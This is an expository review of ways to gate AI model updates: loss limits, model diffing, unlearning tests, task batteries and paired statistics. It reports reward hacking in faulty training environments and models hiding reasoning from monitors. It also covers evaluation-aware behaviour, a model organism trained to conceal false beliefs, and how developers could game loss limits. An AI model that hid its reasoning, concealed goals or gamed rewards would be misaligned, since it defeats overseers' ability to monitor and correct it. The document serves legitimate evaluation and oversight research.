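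The better rate to use as a guide depends on what caused the acceleration. The forum user gw (2026), in *gw's Shortform*, thinks OpenAI was catching up. On this account, the company failed to scale up pretraining for two years, then solved its problems and applied the research it had accumulated, using computing power it already had. Greg Brockman, OpenAI's president, described the base model from around March 2026 as two years of research coming to fruition at once. gw isn't certain of this explanation but thinks any alternative has to be more convincing. If it is right, the steep line should flatten once OpenAI has caught up. Pachocki expects the opposite. According to Lorica (2026), in *The Case Against a Single AI Speed Limit*, he thinks a burst of advances in training algorithms could come as early as 2027, with AI contributing to them. The steep line covers less than a year, which is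 too short to show which view is right.

The flat part of the curve is a bigger problem for the proposal. Loss differed little between GPT-4 and GPT-5.2, although OpenAI's models improved enormously in the almost three years between them. *The Extreme Inefficiency of RL for Frontier Models*, from the Oxford Martin AI Governance Initiative, describes how developers turned from larger pretraining runs to large amounts of reinforcement learning, which produced o1, o3 and GPT-5 with dramatic improvements in reasoning. A loss limit set a little below GPT-4's level would have allowed nearly all of this improvement.

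### Models with the same loss and different abilities

Kaplan (2026), in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier*, bases his first objection on this period. He grants that loss is an excellent research tool that can forecast how strong a model will be after pretraining, and he considers it a far better guide to ability than the total computing power used in training. But pretraining loss does not depend on reinforcement learning, so it does not measure what a model gains from that training. He compared OpenAI's published losses with scores on Anthropic's capability index, an internal version of the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI) from the research group Epoch AI.

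| Model | Pretraining loss | Score on Anthropic's index |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o | 0.904 | 127 |
| o1 | 0.904 | 142.5 |
| o3 | 0.902 | 149 |
| GPT-4.5 | 0.876 | 137 |

A limit of 0.90 would have blocked GPT-4.5 but allowed o3, which scored 12 points higher. Epoch AI finds that the best score on the original index has risen by 14 points a year since the first reasoning models appeared in September 2024. At that rate, the 22 points between GPT-4o and o3 equal about a year and a half of progress at the frontier, while the loss changed by 0.002.

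Anthropic's models followed the same pattern. Claude 3.5, 3.6 and 3.7 Sonnet all had a loss of 0.279, but scored 130, 132.9 and 140.5. In 2026, Anthropic's scores have again risen as its losses have fallen, but not in a fixed proportion. From Claude Fable 5 to Fable 5.1, the score rose by 4.7 points while the loss fell by 0.002. From Opus 5.5 to Fable 5.2, the score rose by 2 points while the loss fell by 0.006, so the gain per unit of loss was about seven times as large in the first step as in the second. METR also found that the fall in OpenAI's loss had sped up in 2026 without a similar acceleration in its models' ECI scores. A developer therefore can't expect a loss limit that matches an ECI threshold for one model to match it for the next.

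Kaplan's comparison is partly explained by the fact that GPT-4.5 was not a reasoning model, so OpenAI had not given it the kind of reinforcement learning that produced o1 and o3. Its loss may indicate how capable such training could have made it, and a limit based on that potential could reasonably stop GPT-4.5 first. Forecasting a model's potential is useful at the end of pretraining, when the developer decides what to do next. But loss can forecast potential well and still be a bad basis for limiting actual capability, because it doesn't measure how much of that potential the developer has since brought out, and o3 was in fact more capable than GPT-4.5.

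### How to make the loss look worse

Developers normally want the lowest loss they can get, but a developer close to a loss limit would gain from a loss that looked higher than it should. Kaplan expects a version of Goodhart's law, the observation that a measure becomes unreliable once people have reason to aim at it. 机器之心 lists his examples of what a developer could do: change how the size of the training steps shrinks towards the end of a run, add secondary training objectives, leave a mismatch between the format of the training data and that of the test text, or train by text diffusion, in which a model refines a whole passage instead of predicting the next token. None of these changes would necessarily weaken the model after reinforcement learning.

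They also cost almost nothing, because no customer pays for pretraining loss. But a company that wanted a low score on a broad index of abilities would have to make its product worse or misreport the result, and an auditor is more likely to catch the misreporting.

Larsen, Lifland and Westover (2026), in *Analysis of limiting pre-training perplexity as a pacing proposal*, give the extreme case of a model that never uses the letter Z. It could still be extremely capable, but its loss on ordinary text would be infinite because it gives every token containing a Z a probability of zero. Anyone would notice that, but a milder version could also keep a capable model's loss above a limit. If one token in a thousand contains the letter and the model gives each of these a probability of $e^{-100}$, they alone add 0.1 to the average loss, which is more than the difference in loss between GPT-3.5 and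 GPT-4.

Larsen and his co-authors would have technical auditors read the training code and data to catch such tricks. The auditors might also train the model a little further to see whether a skill the company had hidden comes back. Cases in which nobody has clearly cheated are harder. A company may have honest reasons to train a model to predict several tokens at once or to split text in an unusual way, and either change could distort the comparison. A third party with a secret test text could stop a developer from spoiling its score on one known dataset, but not from changing the training in these ways.

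Whether this counts against loss depends on the alternatives. Davidmanheim thinks pretraining loss is harder to manipulate than most other plausible measures, but agrees that deliberate sabotage on a given dataset would be easy. Kaplan's comparison with the index seems fair for a company that sells the model it tests. The comparison is weaker for a model that a company keeps for internal use, because it would not lose customers over a poor published score.

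### More reinforcement learning on smaller models

Kaplan's third objection is that developers would respond to a limit on pretraining by applying very intense reinforcement learning to smaller, cheaper base models. They might even move ordinary next-token prediction into the reinforcement learning stage, where the limit would not apply.

Kaplan thinks this route may be more dangerous. In reinforcement learning, a model practises in environments, which are simulated tasks with automatic rewards. Anthropic runs thousands of them. If the reward in one environment has a flaw, intense training can teach the model to maximise its score instead of doing the task. Anthropic has linked some recent misconduct by its models to faulty environments. In Kaplan's experience, larger base models generalise better from training meant to make them behave well. As evidence, he published the results of an automated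 audit of four Claude models that entered post-training at about the same time. Higher scores mean more misaligned behaviour. Haiku 5.5 scored 3.19, Sonnet 5.5 scored 3.10, Opus 5.5 scored 2.79 and Fable 5.2, built on the strongest base model, scored 2.67.

Kaplan calls this evidence preliminary, and it is thin, covering only four models from one company. Fable 5.2 also showed the most awareness of being tested, which may be why it behaved better. The comparison doesn't directly test his claim either, since it compares different base models rather than different intensities of reinforcement learning on the same one.

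OpenAI worries about the opposite danger. It found that as the loss falls, models can complete more tasks without writing out their reasoning, which leaves a monitor less to read. Kaplan accepts this finding and adds that Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5.1 can control its written reasoning on request better than earlier models could. He answers that monitoring models can improve along with the models they monitor. They may, but even a better monitor can't read reasoning that a model never wrote down. Both dangers are plausible, and the published evidence doesn't show which is greater. A limit on loss alone would reduce the danger OpenAI describes but could increase the one Anthropic describes.

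### How fast models improve when the loss stays the same

Neither company's figures show how much progress would continue under a limit. Ivanov, in *At fixed perplexity, open weight models improve 52%*, estimated this in November 2026 from open-weight models, which anyone can download and measure. He took every reasoning model for which both an ECI score and the base model were available, except DeepSeek V4 Pro, which was too large for his machine. This left 19 models, released between January 2025 and July 2026, with between 8 billion and a trillion weights. He then fitted the equation

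$$\text{ECI} = \alpha + \beta L + \gamma t$$

where $L$ is the loss of the base model, normalised so that the way of splitting text makes no difference, and $t$ is the release date of the finished model. The coefficient $\gamma$ is the yearly gain among models with equal loss. Ivanov estimated it at 6.9 points, with a 95% interval from 4.8 to 9.0. The fit was close, with an R² of 0.90, which means that loss and date together account for 90% of the variation in the scores.

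The best open-weight reasoning models improved by 13.3 points a year. A rate of 6.9 points a year is 52% of that, with a 95% interval from 35% to 75%. If the result carried over to the leading companies, a fixed limit on loss would at most halve the speed of progress. A gain of 10 points would then take about 17 months instead of nine.

The philosopher Toby Ord suspected that the shape of OpenAI's curve was partly an artefact, because OpenAI measured loss on code and recent models train with more emphasis on code. Ivanov calculated loss on three mixtures of text, one from the web, one of code and one of miscellaneous material, each made up of three datasets. All the material dated from after the models' training data ended, so none of them could have memorised it. Losses on the three mixtures were strongly correlated, and the main result hardly changed between them. This makes it less likely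 that using code distorted OpenAI's curve. Some doubt remains, because that curve rests on one small dataset from one company's codebase, and Ivanov found that single datasets did not always agree as closely as the mixtures.

He is unsure whether the 52% would hold for the leading companies, especially under a limit that left post-training and inference compute as the only ways to improve models. The figure could rise because developers would move people and computing power into those areas, or it could fall if the gains from working on the same base models ran out. The estimate changed more when he restricted the data, for example to models from a single developer, but 52% stayed within the error range each time.

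The equation has two weaknesses. Its date term covers everything that changed over those 18 months, including any tendency to train models on material resembling the benchmarks. The ratio also compares two different groups, because the 6.9 points describe all 19 models while the 13.3 points describe only the best ones at each moment. Even so, the result is direct evidence that much of recent progress did not need a lower loss, and it agrees with the much rougher evidence from GPT-4o, o1 and o3.

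### What a loss limit would hold back

A loss limit would hold back the next generation of base models and the abilities that come mainly from pretraining. The most important of these for safety may be the ability to solve hard problems without visible reasoning. If that ability grows as the loss falls, freezing the loss would preserve the monitoring that companies now rely on. Pachocki's condition for lifting the limit, a successor to that monitoring, would then suit the danger well. The limit would also delay any other abilities that appear below a loss of 0.70, even if nobody had predicted them.

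A limit on pretraining loss would not restrict the updates that developers make after pretraining, because reinforcement learning, fine-tuning, a better harness and more computing at the time of use do not change the base model's loss. Larsen and his co-authors find it plausible that post-training alone could turn today's base models into a superhuman AI researcher, which could then most likely build still smarter systems despite the limit.

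A limit on loss also would not stop companies from finding better ways to train. These improvements would accumulate without being used in a large run, and if someone stole them or a company broke the agreement, the loss could fall very quickly. Zach Stein-Perlman, commenting on Davidmanheim's post, considers this a basic fault of limits on the models themselves, and would rather cap computing power or delay the use of new models. Larsen and colleagues reply that almost every way of slowing AI down leaves some potential for a burst of progress later. They think the delay is worthwhile unless that burst does more harm than the extra time did good, and they add that companies could lift the limit gradually. On balance they favour even a simple loss limit if a reasonable third party enforces it. They prefer other ways of slowing down, though, and would also like to restrict research on pretraining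 methods.

A loss limit is more informative when a model fails it than when a model passes. A developer has good reason to halt and examine a base model whose loss is lower than that of any model it has handled before, even if no test has yet found a dangerous ability. A loss above the limit is weak evidence of safety, because o3 would have passed a limit that the less capable GPT-4.5 would have failed. To find out what an update added after pretraining, a developer has to measure the updated model itself.

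## Measuring what an update added to a model's knowledge

A developer who still has the old version of a model can compare it directly with the new one before choosing any test tasks. Unlike a task test, this comparison might reveal a change that nobody thought to look for. But two versions of a model also differ in many harmless ways, and few available measures can distinguish these differences from a new ability.

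### Divergence between the old and new outputs

The Kullback–Leibler divergence measures how far apart the two versions' probabilities for the next token are, given the same text:

$$D = \sum_{v} p_{\text{new}}(v)\,\ln\frac{p_{\text{new}}(v)}{p_{\text{old}}(v)}$$

The sum runs over all tokens $v$. The result is in nats, the unit of surprise for natural logarithms. It is zero only if the two versions agree exactly. Evaluators usually average it over many prompts.

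A rare skill hardly changes this average. If the divergence is 5 nats on the one prompt in 10,000 that uses a new skill, and zero on the rest, the average is 0.0005 nats. A harmless change of tone that shifts every prompt by 0.02 nats would give an average 40 times as large. *Excess Description Length of Learning Generalizable Predictors* (Donoway, Joren and colleagues, 2026) derives the same result for loss. If a model learns a rule that lowers its loss by $\Delta$ on a share $\pi$ of all inputs, its average loss falls by only about $\pi\Delta$.

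An evaluator could look at the largest divergence instead of the average, but this works only if the sample contains a prompt that involves the skill. A random sample of 10,000 prompts would contain no such prompt about 37% of the time, and a sample of 30,000 about 5% of the time. Even if the sample did contain one, the evaluator would have to distinguish it from all the prompts on which the versions differ for unimportant reasons.

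Divergence also doesn't distinguish improvement from decline. Suppose the old model answers a yes-or-no question correctly with a probability of 10% and the new one with 90%. The divergence is 1.76 nats, and it would be the same if the update had reduced the probability from 90% to 10%. A model newly trained to refuse chemistry questions diverges sharply from its predecessor on those questions, although its knowledge of chemistry is unchanged. Divergence therefore measures how much behaviour changed, whereas a gate requires a measure of whether ability rose.

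Researchers can also magnify the difference between two versions to bring rare changes to the surface. Goodfire's *model diff amplification* works on logits, the raw scores that a model converts into probabilities:

$$z_{\text{amplified}} = z_{\text{after}} + \alpha\,(z_{\text{after}} - z_{\text{before}})$$

The evaluator generates text from the amplified scores. Suppose training raised the odds of an unwanted continuation from one in a million to one in 10,000 without changing the scores of the alternatives. With $\alpha = 1$, the odds rise by another factor of 100, to one in 100, and the continuation will probably appear in a few hundred samples. But *Diff Mining* (Kocher, West et al., 2026) points out that the evaluator has to tune $\alpha$. A change that starts out very small may need so much amplification that the text stops making sense.

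### How many bits a model needs to learn something

Description length comes closer to measuring learning. Like loss, it measures surprise, here in bits, but it does so while the model is still learning. In prequential coding, the evaluator has the model predict the first answer in a dataset, records how many bits are needed to encode the actual answer using that prediction, trains the model on that answer, and repeats these steps for each remaining answer. The total number of bits is the dataset's description length for that model and training method.

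Some of this cost is noise that no amount of training would remove. Donoway and her co-authors therefore subtract what the finished model would need to encode the same number of fresh examples, and call the remainder excess description length:

$$\text{EDL} = \sum_{i=1}^{n} \ell_i - n\,L_{\text{final}}$$

Here $\ell_i$ is the loss on answer $i$ just before the model trains on it, and $L_{\text{final}}$ is the finished model's average loss on new examples.

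Suppose a test has 100 questions with four possible answers each, so a blind guess has a loss of 2 bits. One model needs two examples to identify the task, and after that its loss is 0.2 bits per question. Its excess over that final loss is 2 × 1.8, or 3.6 bits. Another model improves steadily from 2 bits to 0.2 over the whole set, so its excess is about 90 bits. Both models end up equally good, but the first almost certainly had the ability before training, and the training only brought it out.

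*Bits That Count* tests this on real models, with tasks from arithmetic to multi-step reasoning. Bringing out an ability that a model already has takes orders of magnitude less information than teaching it a new one to a comparable level. In many cases, a few bits in a single example are enough to reach a large part of the model's best performance. *Quantifying Elicitation of Latent Capabilities in Language Models* reaches a similar result by limiting how many weights can change. Training only 10 to 100 randomly chosen weights closed up to half of the performance gap between the pretrained model and a fully fine-tuned one, and training thousands to tens of thousands closed 95%. This is another reason not to exempt small updates from testing.

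However, it is hard to base a limit on the number of bits. An update may add a lot of information about medieval French and be harmless. On a dangerous topic, a low reading can be worrying, because the model may have already known the material and needed little training. But the reading is also near zero if the model learned nothing. Donoway and her co-authors show this with random labels, which a model can memorise without improving on new examples. A developer can tell the two cases apart only by checking how well the model performs after the update.

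A related measure, epiplexity, is the amount of structure that a learner with limited computing power can extract from data. *From Entropy to Epiplexity* (2026) states that this amount does not depend on whether the structure is useful for any particular task. It does depend on the learner, because a strong model can extract structure from data that looks random to a weak one (Liu, Qi and colleagues, 2026, *Self-Play Only Evolves When Self-Synthetic Pipeline Ensures Learnable Information Gain*). A measurement made with last year's model may therefore be a poor guide to how much a stronger model would learn from the same documents.

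### Learnable information gain

*When Updating Stops Being Learning* (Wang, Li and colleagues, September 2026) turns description length into a working stop condition for models that train on their own output. The paper studies loops in which a model repeatedly writes questions, answers them and trains on the results. In such loops, accuracy typically rises, levels off and then falls. The researchers wanted a warning before the fall that did not require questions with known answers.

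Their measure compares the training texts of consecutive rounds. After each round, they take a fresh copy of a small language model with 160 million weights, the proxy, and train it once through that round's questions and answers, $\mathcal{D}_{t-1}$. They then calculate the proxy's average loss per token on the next round's texts, $\mathcal{D}_t$, and subtract its average loss on the texts it has just learned:

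$$C_t = \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_t) - \bar{\ell}(\mathcal{D}_{t-1})$$

$C_t$ is about zero if the new texts are no harder to predict than the old ones. For a proxy that fits the previous round perfectly, $C_t$ equals the divergence between the two rounds' texts plus the change in their entropy. The rule is to stop once $C_t$ is below a tenth of its first-round value for two rounds in a row.

Wang and colleagues ran six existing self-training methods on a four-billion-parameter model, each for 15 rounds on MATH, a set of competition math problems. They then compared the checkpoints that different stopping rules would have chosen.

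| Stopping rule | Average accuracy | Average round of the chosen checkpoint |
|---|---|---|
| Run all 15 rounds | 39.01% | 15.0 |
| Stop on $C_t$ | 46.32% | 6.3 |
| Stop when accuracy on held-out questions stops rising | 47.01% | 7.7 |
| Pick the best checkpoint in hindsight | 47.15% | 7.7 |

Using $C_t$ to decide when to stop preserved most of what the models would have lost by training too long. It did slightly worse than checking held-out questions, but it works when no such questions are available. It adds about 2% to the computation in a round for a model with eight billion weights. The rule was fairly stable when the researchers recalculated it on random samples a quarter the size of the full data, stopping at the same round in 78% of trials and never more than two rounds away.

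The alarm fails if the task changes. In one run, the researchers switched from MATH to MBPP, a set of short programming tasks. With a proxy fitted to the last round of mathematics, the alarm came two rounds after accuracy peaked. Refitting the proxy on the first round of programming moved the alarm to one round before the peak. So someone has to notice the switch, which may be hard in a system that chooses its own tasks.

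This rule is a quality gate, since it halts training that is no longer worthwhile. It is unsuitable as a safety gate because a model can keep gaining ability when $C_t$ is near zero. In five of the same six runs, accuracy rose by another 0.6 to 1.6 percentage points after the point where the rule would have stopped training. $C_t$ also depends only on the texts and the proxy, not on the main model's weights, so a weak model and a strong one trained on the same texts would get the same value.

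A self-improving system may become much more capable without taking in new information, so a theorem in the same paper could give false comfort. Wang and colleagues prove that a self-improvement loop without outside data or outside checking cannot gain information about the ability it is meant to acquire. But in their own experiments, such a loop raised a model's average on seven mathematics benchmarks from 42.6% to 53.6%. Both can be true because Shannon's measure of information doesn't account for the computation needed to use it. The rules of chess determine the best move in every position, but reading them isn't enough to play well. Liu and colleagues describe self-training as turning information that a model holds but cannot use into a form it can learn from.

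### Reading knowledge from a model's activations

When a model processes text, each of its layers produces a long list of numbers, called activations. A linear probe is a simple formula that tries to read one fact from them:

$$P(\text{yes}) = \sigma(w \cdot h + b)$$

Here $h$ is the list of activations and $\sigma$ maps the result to the range from 0 to 1. An evaluator might give the model descriptions of chemical reactions, label each by whether it produces a toxic gas, and fit $w$ and $b$ on half of them. If the probe classifies the other half correctly, the activations contain the information. The evaluator can compare the old and new versions this way even if the new version refuses to discuss the subject.

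A probe can find information that the model does not use. For example, a model's activations after it processes a recipe may reveal which ingredient is missing, even if no later part of the network uses that fact to produce the answer. To test whether the model uses the information, researchers have to intervene, for instance by shifting the activations along the direction $w$ and checking whether the answers change.

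A probe can also learn the task from its own training examples, so its accuracy may reflect knowledge that the model lacks. *Information-Theoretic Probing with Minimum Description Length* (Voita and Titov, 2020) addresses this by measuring description length, the number of bits needed to encode the labels given the activations. Suppose that probes on two versions of a model both reach 95% accuracy, but one needs 50 examples and the other 5,000. The description length would be far shorter for the first version, because the information is easier to extract from its activations. Voita and Titov found this measure more informative and more stable than ordinary probing. As a way to decide whether a model may be updated, it has the same limitation as a task test, because someone must first choose which knowledge to probe for. Other researchers use probes to look for deliberate underperformance,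 which raises separate problems.

### Searching for differences that nobody specified

Model diffing is meant to avoid that limitation by searching for whatever changed between two versions of a model. Researchers test the methods on model organisms, which are models deliberately given a known peculiarity, so that they can check whether a method finds it.

In *Narrow Finetuning Leaves Clearly Readable Traces in Activation Differences*, Minder, Dumas and colleagues (2025) ran the old and new versions of a model on 10,000 samples of ordinary web text and averaged the difference between their activations at the first five tokens. They translated this average into words, and also added it to the model's activations to see what text the model would produce. A model that had trained on false facts about baking produced baking terms, even though the web text was unrelated to baking. An AI agent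 with access to these results identified the broad aim of the fine-tuning in 91% of 33 model organisms. The best agent that could only chat with the two versions did so in 39%, with ten times as many questions.

The traces were clear because the training was so narrow. The researchers found little or no trace of the broad training that turns a base model into a chat assistant. When they mixed the fine-tuning data with an equal amount of ordinary text, none of their agents averaged a grade above 2 out of 5. Developers mostly train on mixtures, so the 91% is a poor guide to how well the method would work on a real update.

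Diff Mining found more relevant tokens than the activation method at every data mixture Kocher and colleagues tried. They take 1,000 ordinary texts and, at each of the first 30 positions, list the 100 tokens whose logits the update raised most. They then count which tokens appear most often. This requires only the model's logits, not access to its internals, though both versions must split text into tokens in the same way.

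Kocher and colleagues also used the method on a much harder case, a 70-billion-weight model that other researchers had trained to hold 52 false beliefs about how AI training rewards answers, and then to hide them. One of the beliefs was that recipes score better if they contain chocolate. A single pass over ordinary web text brought up tokens related to at least a third of the 52, including "chocolate" and the programming language "Kotlin". Other texts exposed other beliefs, so the result still depends on which text the evaluator chooses. Spanish text brought up words for colours, which matched a belief about answers in Spanish, and school mathematics problems exposed a belief about writing probabilities as odds. They recommend the method as a first pass in an audit, to find leads.

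Other methods look for features, which are patterns of activation that each seem to represent one concept. A crosscoder learns a shared dictionary of features for both versions and marks those that appear in only one. *Delta-Crosscoder* (2026) reserves part of the dictionary for such differences and found the relevant feature in all 10 of its model organisms, while the best rival method found it in 6. *Cross-Architecture Model Diffing with Crosscoders* (2026) applies crosscoders to models from different developers, which would help when an update replaces the base model.

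Features that look new in an updated model often already existed in the old one. *Overcoming Sparsity Artifacts in Crosscoders to Interpret Chat-Tuning* (2025) describes two ways that crosscoder training causes this error. The sparsity penalty can shrink the old model's version of a feature to zero even though the old model uses it. A crosscoder may also record a concept as exclusive to the new model when the old one expresses it through a different combination of features. *Understanding AI from the Inside* (2026), a review of the field, adds that fine-tuning can rotate a feature, so that an old concept appears in a new direction. The review recommends treating apparently new features as hypotheses, and warns that a model may well have an ability even if the dictionary shows no feature for it.

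*Simple LLM Baselines are Competitive for Model Diffing* (Kempf et al., 2026) had a language model read the answers of both versions and describe how they differ, which worked about as well as a more complex method based on features. Google DeepMind's *building and evaluating model diffing agents* goes further by letting an agent write its own prompts. The agent rarely reported a difference between two identical models. Between different models, it found mostly quirks, such as Gemini 3 Flash repeatedly naming the heroes of its stories Elias Thorne. But it also found a real gain in ability that nobody had told it to look for. Gemini 3 Flash could write a text of exactly 37 words or 41 characters every time, while Gemini 2.5 Flash often failed.

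The agent was better at finding a changed behaviour than at working out when it occurs. In the one fine-tuned model organism the team tested, which was trained to assume that its user is a woman, the agent reported several true differences, such as shorter answers and less formatting, but missed the main change. The team attributes this to the model organism's many other, more obvious changes. But real updates also change many things at once, so a dangerous skill could go unnoticed in the same way.

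### Hidden knowledge and absent knowledge

An update may also be meant to remove knowledge. In unlearning, developers try to make a model forget dangerous material. The new version may then fail every question on the subject, but the knowledge may only be hidden. Researchers check by training the model briefly and measuring how much comes back.

In a relearning test, fine-tuning on the same facts being tested would teach them again. Deeb and Roger (2024), in *Do Unlearning Methods Remove Information from Language Model Weights?*, instead fine-tuned on some of the forgotten facts and tested the model on others that could not be guessed from them. For information from pretraining, this recovered at least 88% of the original accuracy with every method they tested that left the model's other abilities intact. *Understanding the Dilemma of Unlearning for Large Language Models* (2025) found that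 forgotten knowledge can sometimes be recovered without training. With six unlearning methods, either the knowledge came back when the researchers made the model give more weight to keywords in the prompt, or the unlearning had damaged the model much more widely.

Fine-tuning restores unlearned knowledge much more easily than it teaches knowledge a model never acquired. In *Deep Ignorance*, O'Brien and colleagues (2025) removed texts related to biological threats from the pretraining data and trained models with 6.9 billion weights on the rest. These models withstood fine-tuning on up to 300 million tokens of such text, over ten times as much as models protected by earlier methods applied after pretraining, and their other abilities did not suffer. This contrast with unlearning is the best evidence that a relearning test measures a real difference in knowledge, because the test separates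 models that answer questions equally badly.

The filtered models could still use dangerous information if it appeared in the prompt. An update that gave such a model a search tool could therefore restore much of the ability without changing its weights. A relearning test done before that update would not have predicted this, so anyone deciding whether to allow the update would have to test the model together with its tools.

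### Deciding which updates need a closer look

Relearning is the most suitable of these methods for deciding whether to allow an update, because it produces a score on the dangerous subject itself. A developer could give the old and new versions the same short course of fine-tuning and compare how many examples each needs to reach a set score. If the old version needs 5,000 examples and the new one needs 50, the new version already had most of the knowledge and got it from the update, even if it refused every question before the fine-tuning. Slow relearning doesn't prove that the knowledge is missing, because different training might bring it out, so any limit based on this test would need a generous safety margin.

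The other measures are useful for starting an investigation but not for clearing an update. No level of divergence, description length or $C_t$ marks the point at which a model becomes dangerous. Model diffing produces a list of leads rather than a number, and an empty list is weak evidence that an update is safe. Suppose that 5% of updates add a dangerous ability and that a diffing method detects a third of these, as Diff Mining did with the hidden beliefs. Even if the method never raised a false alarm, a clean result would lower the chance that an update is dangerous only from 5% to 3.4%. A detection rate of 91% would lower it to about 0.5%, but so far that rate holds only for narrow fine-tuning.

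A positive finding is much more useful than a negative one. If the tokens that an update raised most include the names of pathogens or software exploits, the developer has a specific reason to test for those skills, and a false alarm wastes only the time spent on testing. Diff Mining reads only 30,000 positions of text with its usual settings, so a developer could run it on every checkpoint. The sensible rule is to use such a comparison to add tests, but never to remove any.

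## Comparing the old and new model on test tasks

The most direct way to find out what an update added is to give both versions the same tasks and compare how many each completes. A fixed set of such tasks is called a task battery. Its score is easier to interpret than a divergence or a list of changed words because it measures performance on work that people might want done, or might want nobody to be able to do. But every score has some error, which a gate must allow for.

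### Tests of dangerous skills

In biology, the easiest tests to run are multiple-choice questions about hazardous organisms and laboratory methods, which a program can mark. In harder tests, the model must say what to change in a failed experiment, which depends on practical experience that textbooks seldom contain. An uplift trial comes closest to the actual harm. Researchers randomly assign novices to work with either the model or ordinary resources such as a search engine, and the difference between the groups' results is the model's uplift. One such study, on the development of biological weapons, took months, so a developer can't run a trial like this on every update.

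In cybersecurity, evaluators often use capture-the-flag exercises. The model gets access to a program or server with a deliberate weakness and must retrieve a secret string, the flag, which proves the break-in worked. Larger exercises connect several machines into a simulated company network and require a long chain of steps. In these exercises, the evaluator should record how far each version gets, not only whether it finishes. If the old model reaches step 3 of a ten-step attack and the new one reaches step 8, both fail the exercise, but the new one is much closer to a working attack.

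For AI research, the tasks are usually engineering problems with a measurable result. METR's *Measuring AI Uplift on a Fixed Research Task* (2026) describes a pilot that randomly assigned participants to Claude Opus 4.6 or the newer Claude Fable 5 and gave them eight hours of active working time to make a fine-tuning script run faster. The Fable 5 group reached the Opus group's eight-hour result after about 4.4 hours, a speed-up of 1.8 times. A result in hours of human work is easy to understand, but everyone worked on the same problem, and the gap between the models could be quite different on another.

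### Time horizons

A time horizon, the length of task that a model completes half the time, condenses the results of many tasks into one number. The tasks in METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* come mainly from software engineering, machine learning and cybersecurity, and a program can check each result. METR pays skilled professionals to do most of the tasks and takes the geometric mean of their successful times, which one very slow attempt distorts less than an ordinary average. For the remaining tasks it relies on estimates or on times from its own quality checks. The model then attempts every task six times, and METR fits a curve for its chance of success:

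$$P(\text{success}) = \sigma\big(\beta(\ln h - \ln t)\big)$$

Here $t$ is the human time for the task, $h$ is the model's horizon, and $\beta$ determines how sharply success falls as tasks get longer. The function $\sigma$ is the same S-shaped curve as before, so the chance of success is 50% when $t = h$. With a horizon of 12 hours and a $\beta$ of 1, a model would succeed at 80% of three-hour tasks and 20% of 48-hour tasks. The horizon is measured in human working time, not the model's, and AI agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. The human times are for people who are new to the project, such as a freelancer, and an experienced employee would often need less time.

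Testing a model once on each of six tasks measures its ability much more precisely than testing it six times on one task. GPT-5 had a time horizon of about 2 hours and 17 minutes. Among tasks that take people between 90 minutes and three hours, it always succeeded at about a third, always failed at another third, and had mixed results on the rest. If it succeeded half the time on the mixed third, an evaluator who treated every run as independent would underestimate the standard error by more than half. An evaluator has to add tasks to reduce the true standard error.

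The human times are uncertain too, although METR's calculation treats them as exact. ErnestScribbler (2026), in *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend*, calculated that every horizon would shift by a factor of 2.3 if METR's testers were systematically too fast or too slow by as much as individual testers differ from one another. Accounting for failed human attempts would raise horizons by 28% to 47%. METR had left these out because people often failed for reasons unrelated to the difficulty of the task. The doubling time changed by less than 10% in every variation.

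A comparison of two horizons is more reliable than either horizon alone. Both versions of a model face the same tasks with the same human times, so an error that makes every task look twice as long doubles both horizons and leaves their ratio unchanged. The error doesn't cancel if a policy instead sets a fixed threshold, such as 40 hours. If the human times could be off by up to a factor of 2.3 in either direction, a model measured at 27 hours could have a horizon anywhere from 12 to 62 hours.

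This kind of evaluation takes METR at least one to two weeks. The runs should take about a day, but equipment breaks, tasks need repairs, and reviewers have to read the runs in which the model may have cheated.

### Capability indices

Ho, Denain and colleagues (2025), in *A Rosetta Stone for AI benchmarks*, present the method behind the Epoch Capabilities Index. They apply item response theory, the method from psychological testing that Romero-Alvarado and colleagues used for single capabilities, to whole benchmarks:

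$$\text{score}(m,b) = \sigma\big(\alpha_b(C_m - D_b)\big)$$

$C_m$ is the capability of model $m$, $D_b$ is the difficulty of benchmark $b$, and $\alpha_b$ is the benchmark's slope. A computer searches for the values that best fit all the known scores. Ho and his co-authors used about 40 benchmarks and 200 models. Two models with no benchmark in common are still comparable if other models' scores link their benchmarks.

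Each point on such an index multiplies the odds of success on a given benchmark by a fixed factor. On a benchmark with a slope of 0.1 per point, a gain of ten points would raise a score from 50% to 73%, and the next ten points would raise it to 88%. The index's scale is arbitrary. In the original version, the best models gained about 0.6 units a year, roughly the difference between GPT-4.5 and GPT-5. Epoch AI later changed the scale, which moved GPT-5 from 2.7 to 150.

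An index is good for tracking general progress. In simulations, Ho and colleagues could reliably detect a doubling of the rate of progress within two to three months. That may be too slow to stop an individual update, because time horizons growing at twice their present rate would increase two- to threefold in that time.

Narrow skills are a bigger problem, because a large change in one barely moves an index, just as it barely moves an average divergence. If an update raised a model's score by 20 percentage points on one of 40 benchmarks and changed nothing else, the index would rise about as much as if every score had gone up by half a point. A high score also doesn't show what a model can do in a particular job. Hong (2026), in *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, tried six models on real tasks from Epoch AI's work. None of them met the standard the organisation expects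 of an employee, including the two at the top of Epoch AI's index.

### The error in a difference

Imagine that both versions of a model answer the same 500 questions about network intrusions. The new version gets 40 questions right that the old one got wrong, or 8%, and gets 25 wrong that the old one got right, or 5%. On all the others, both are right or both are wrong. The score has therefore risen by 3 percentage points. If $g$ is the share gained, $l$ the share lost and $n$ the number of questions, the standard error of the difference is

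$$SE = \sqrt{\frac{g + l - (g-l)^2}{n}}$$

This gives a standard error of 1.6 points. The 95% interval extends 1.96 standard errors to each side of the measured difference, from −0.1 to 6.1 points. It includes zero, so by the usual convention the change is not statistically significant.

The calculation is paired: it compares the two versions question by question. An evaluator who treated overall scores of, say, 60% and 63% as results from two separate sets of questions would get a standard error of 3.1 points, nearly twice the paired figure. Pairing helps because some questions are harder than others for both versions, and this variation drops out when the evaluator looks only at the questions on which the versions' results differ. An unpaired test would need almost four times as many questions for the same precision.

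### Why a safety gate should test the upper bound

It would be a mistake to let this update through because the test found no significant change, since a test can miss a change if it is too small. With 500 questions and this much disagreement between the versions, the test would miss a true gain of 3 points about half the time. A developer who wanted to pass could make a significant result less likely by using fewer questions.

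The usual convention is to assume that nothing has changed, which protects people from announcing an improvement that isn't real. For a safety gate, the evaluator has to assume instead that the update is too strong and require evidence against that. The evaluator calculates the largest gain still compatible with the results and compares it with the limit. Here, the one-sided 95% upper bound is 5.6 points, calculated as the measured gain plus 1.645 standard errors. The update would therefore pass a gate with a limit of 6 points but fail one with a limit of 5.

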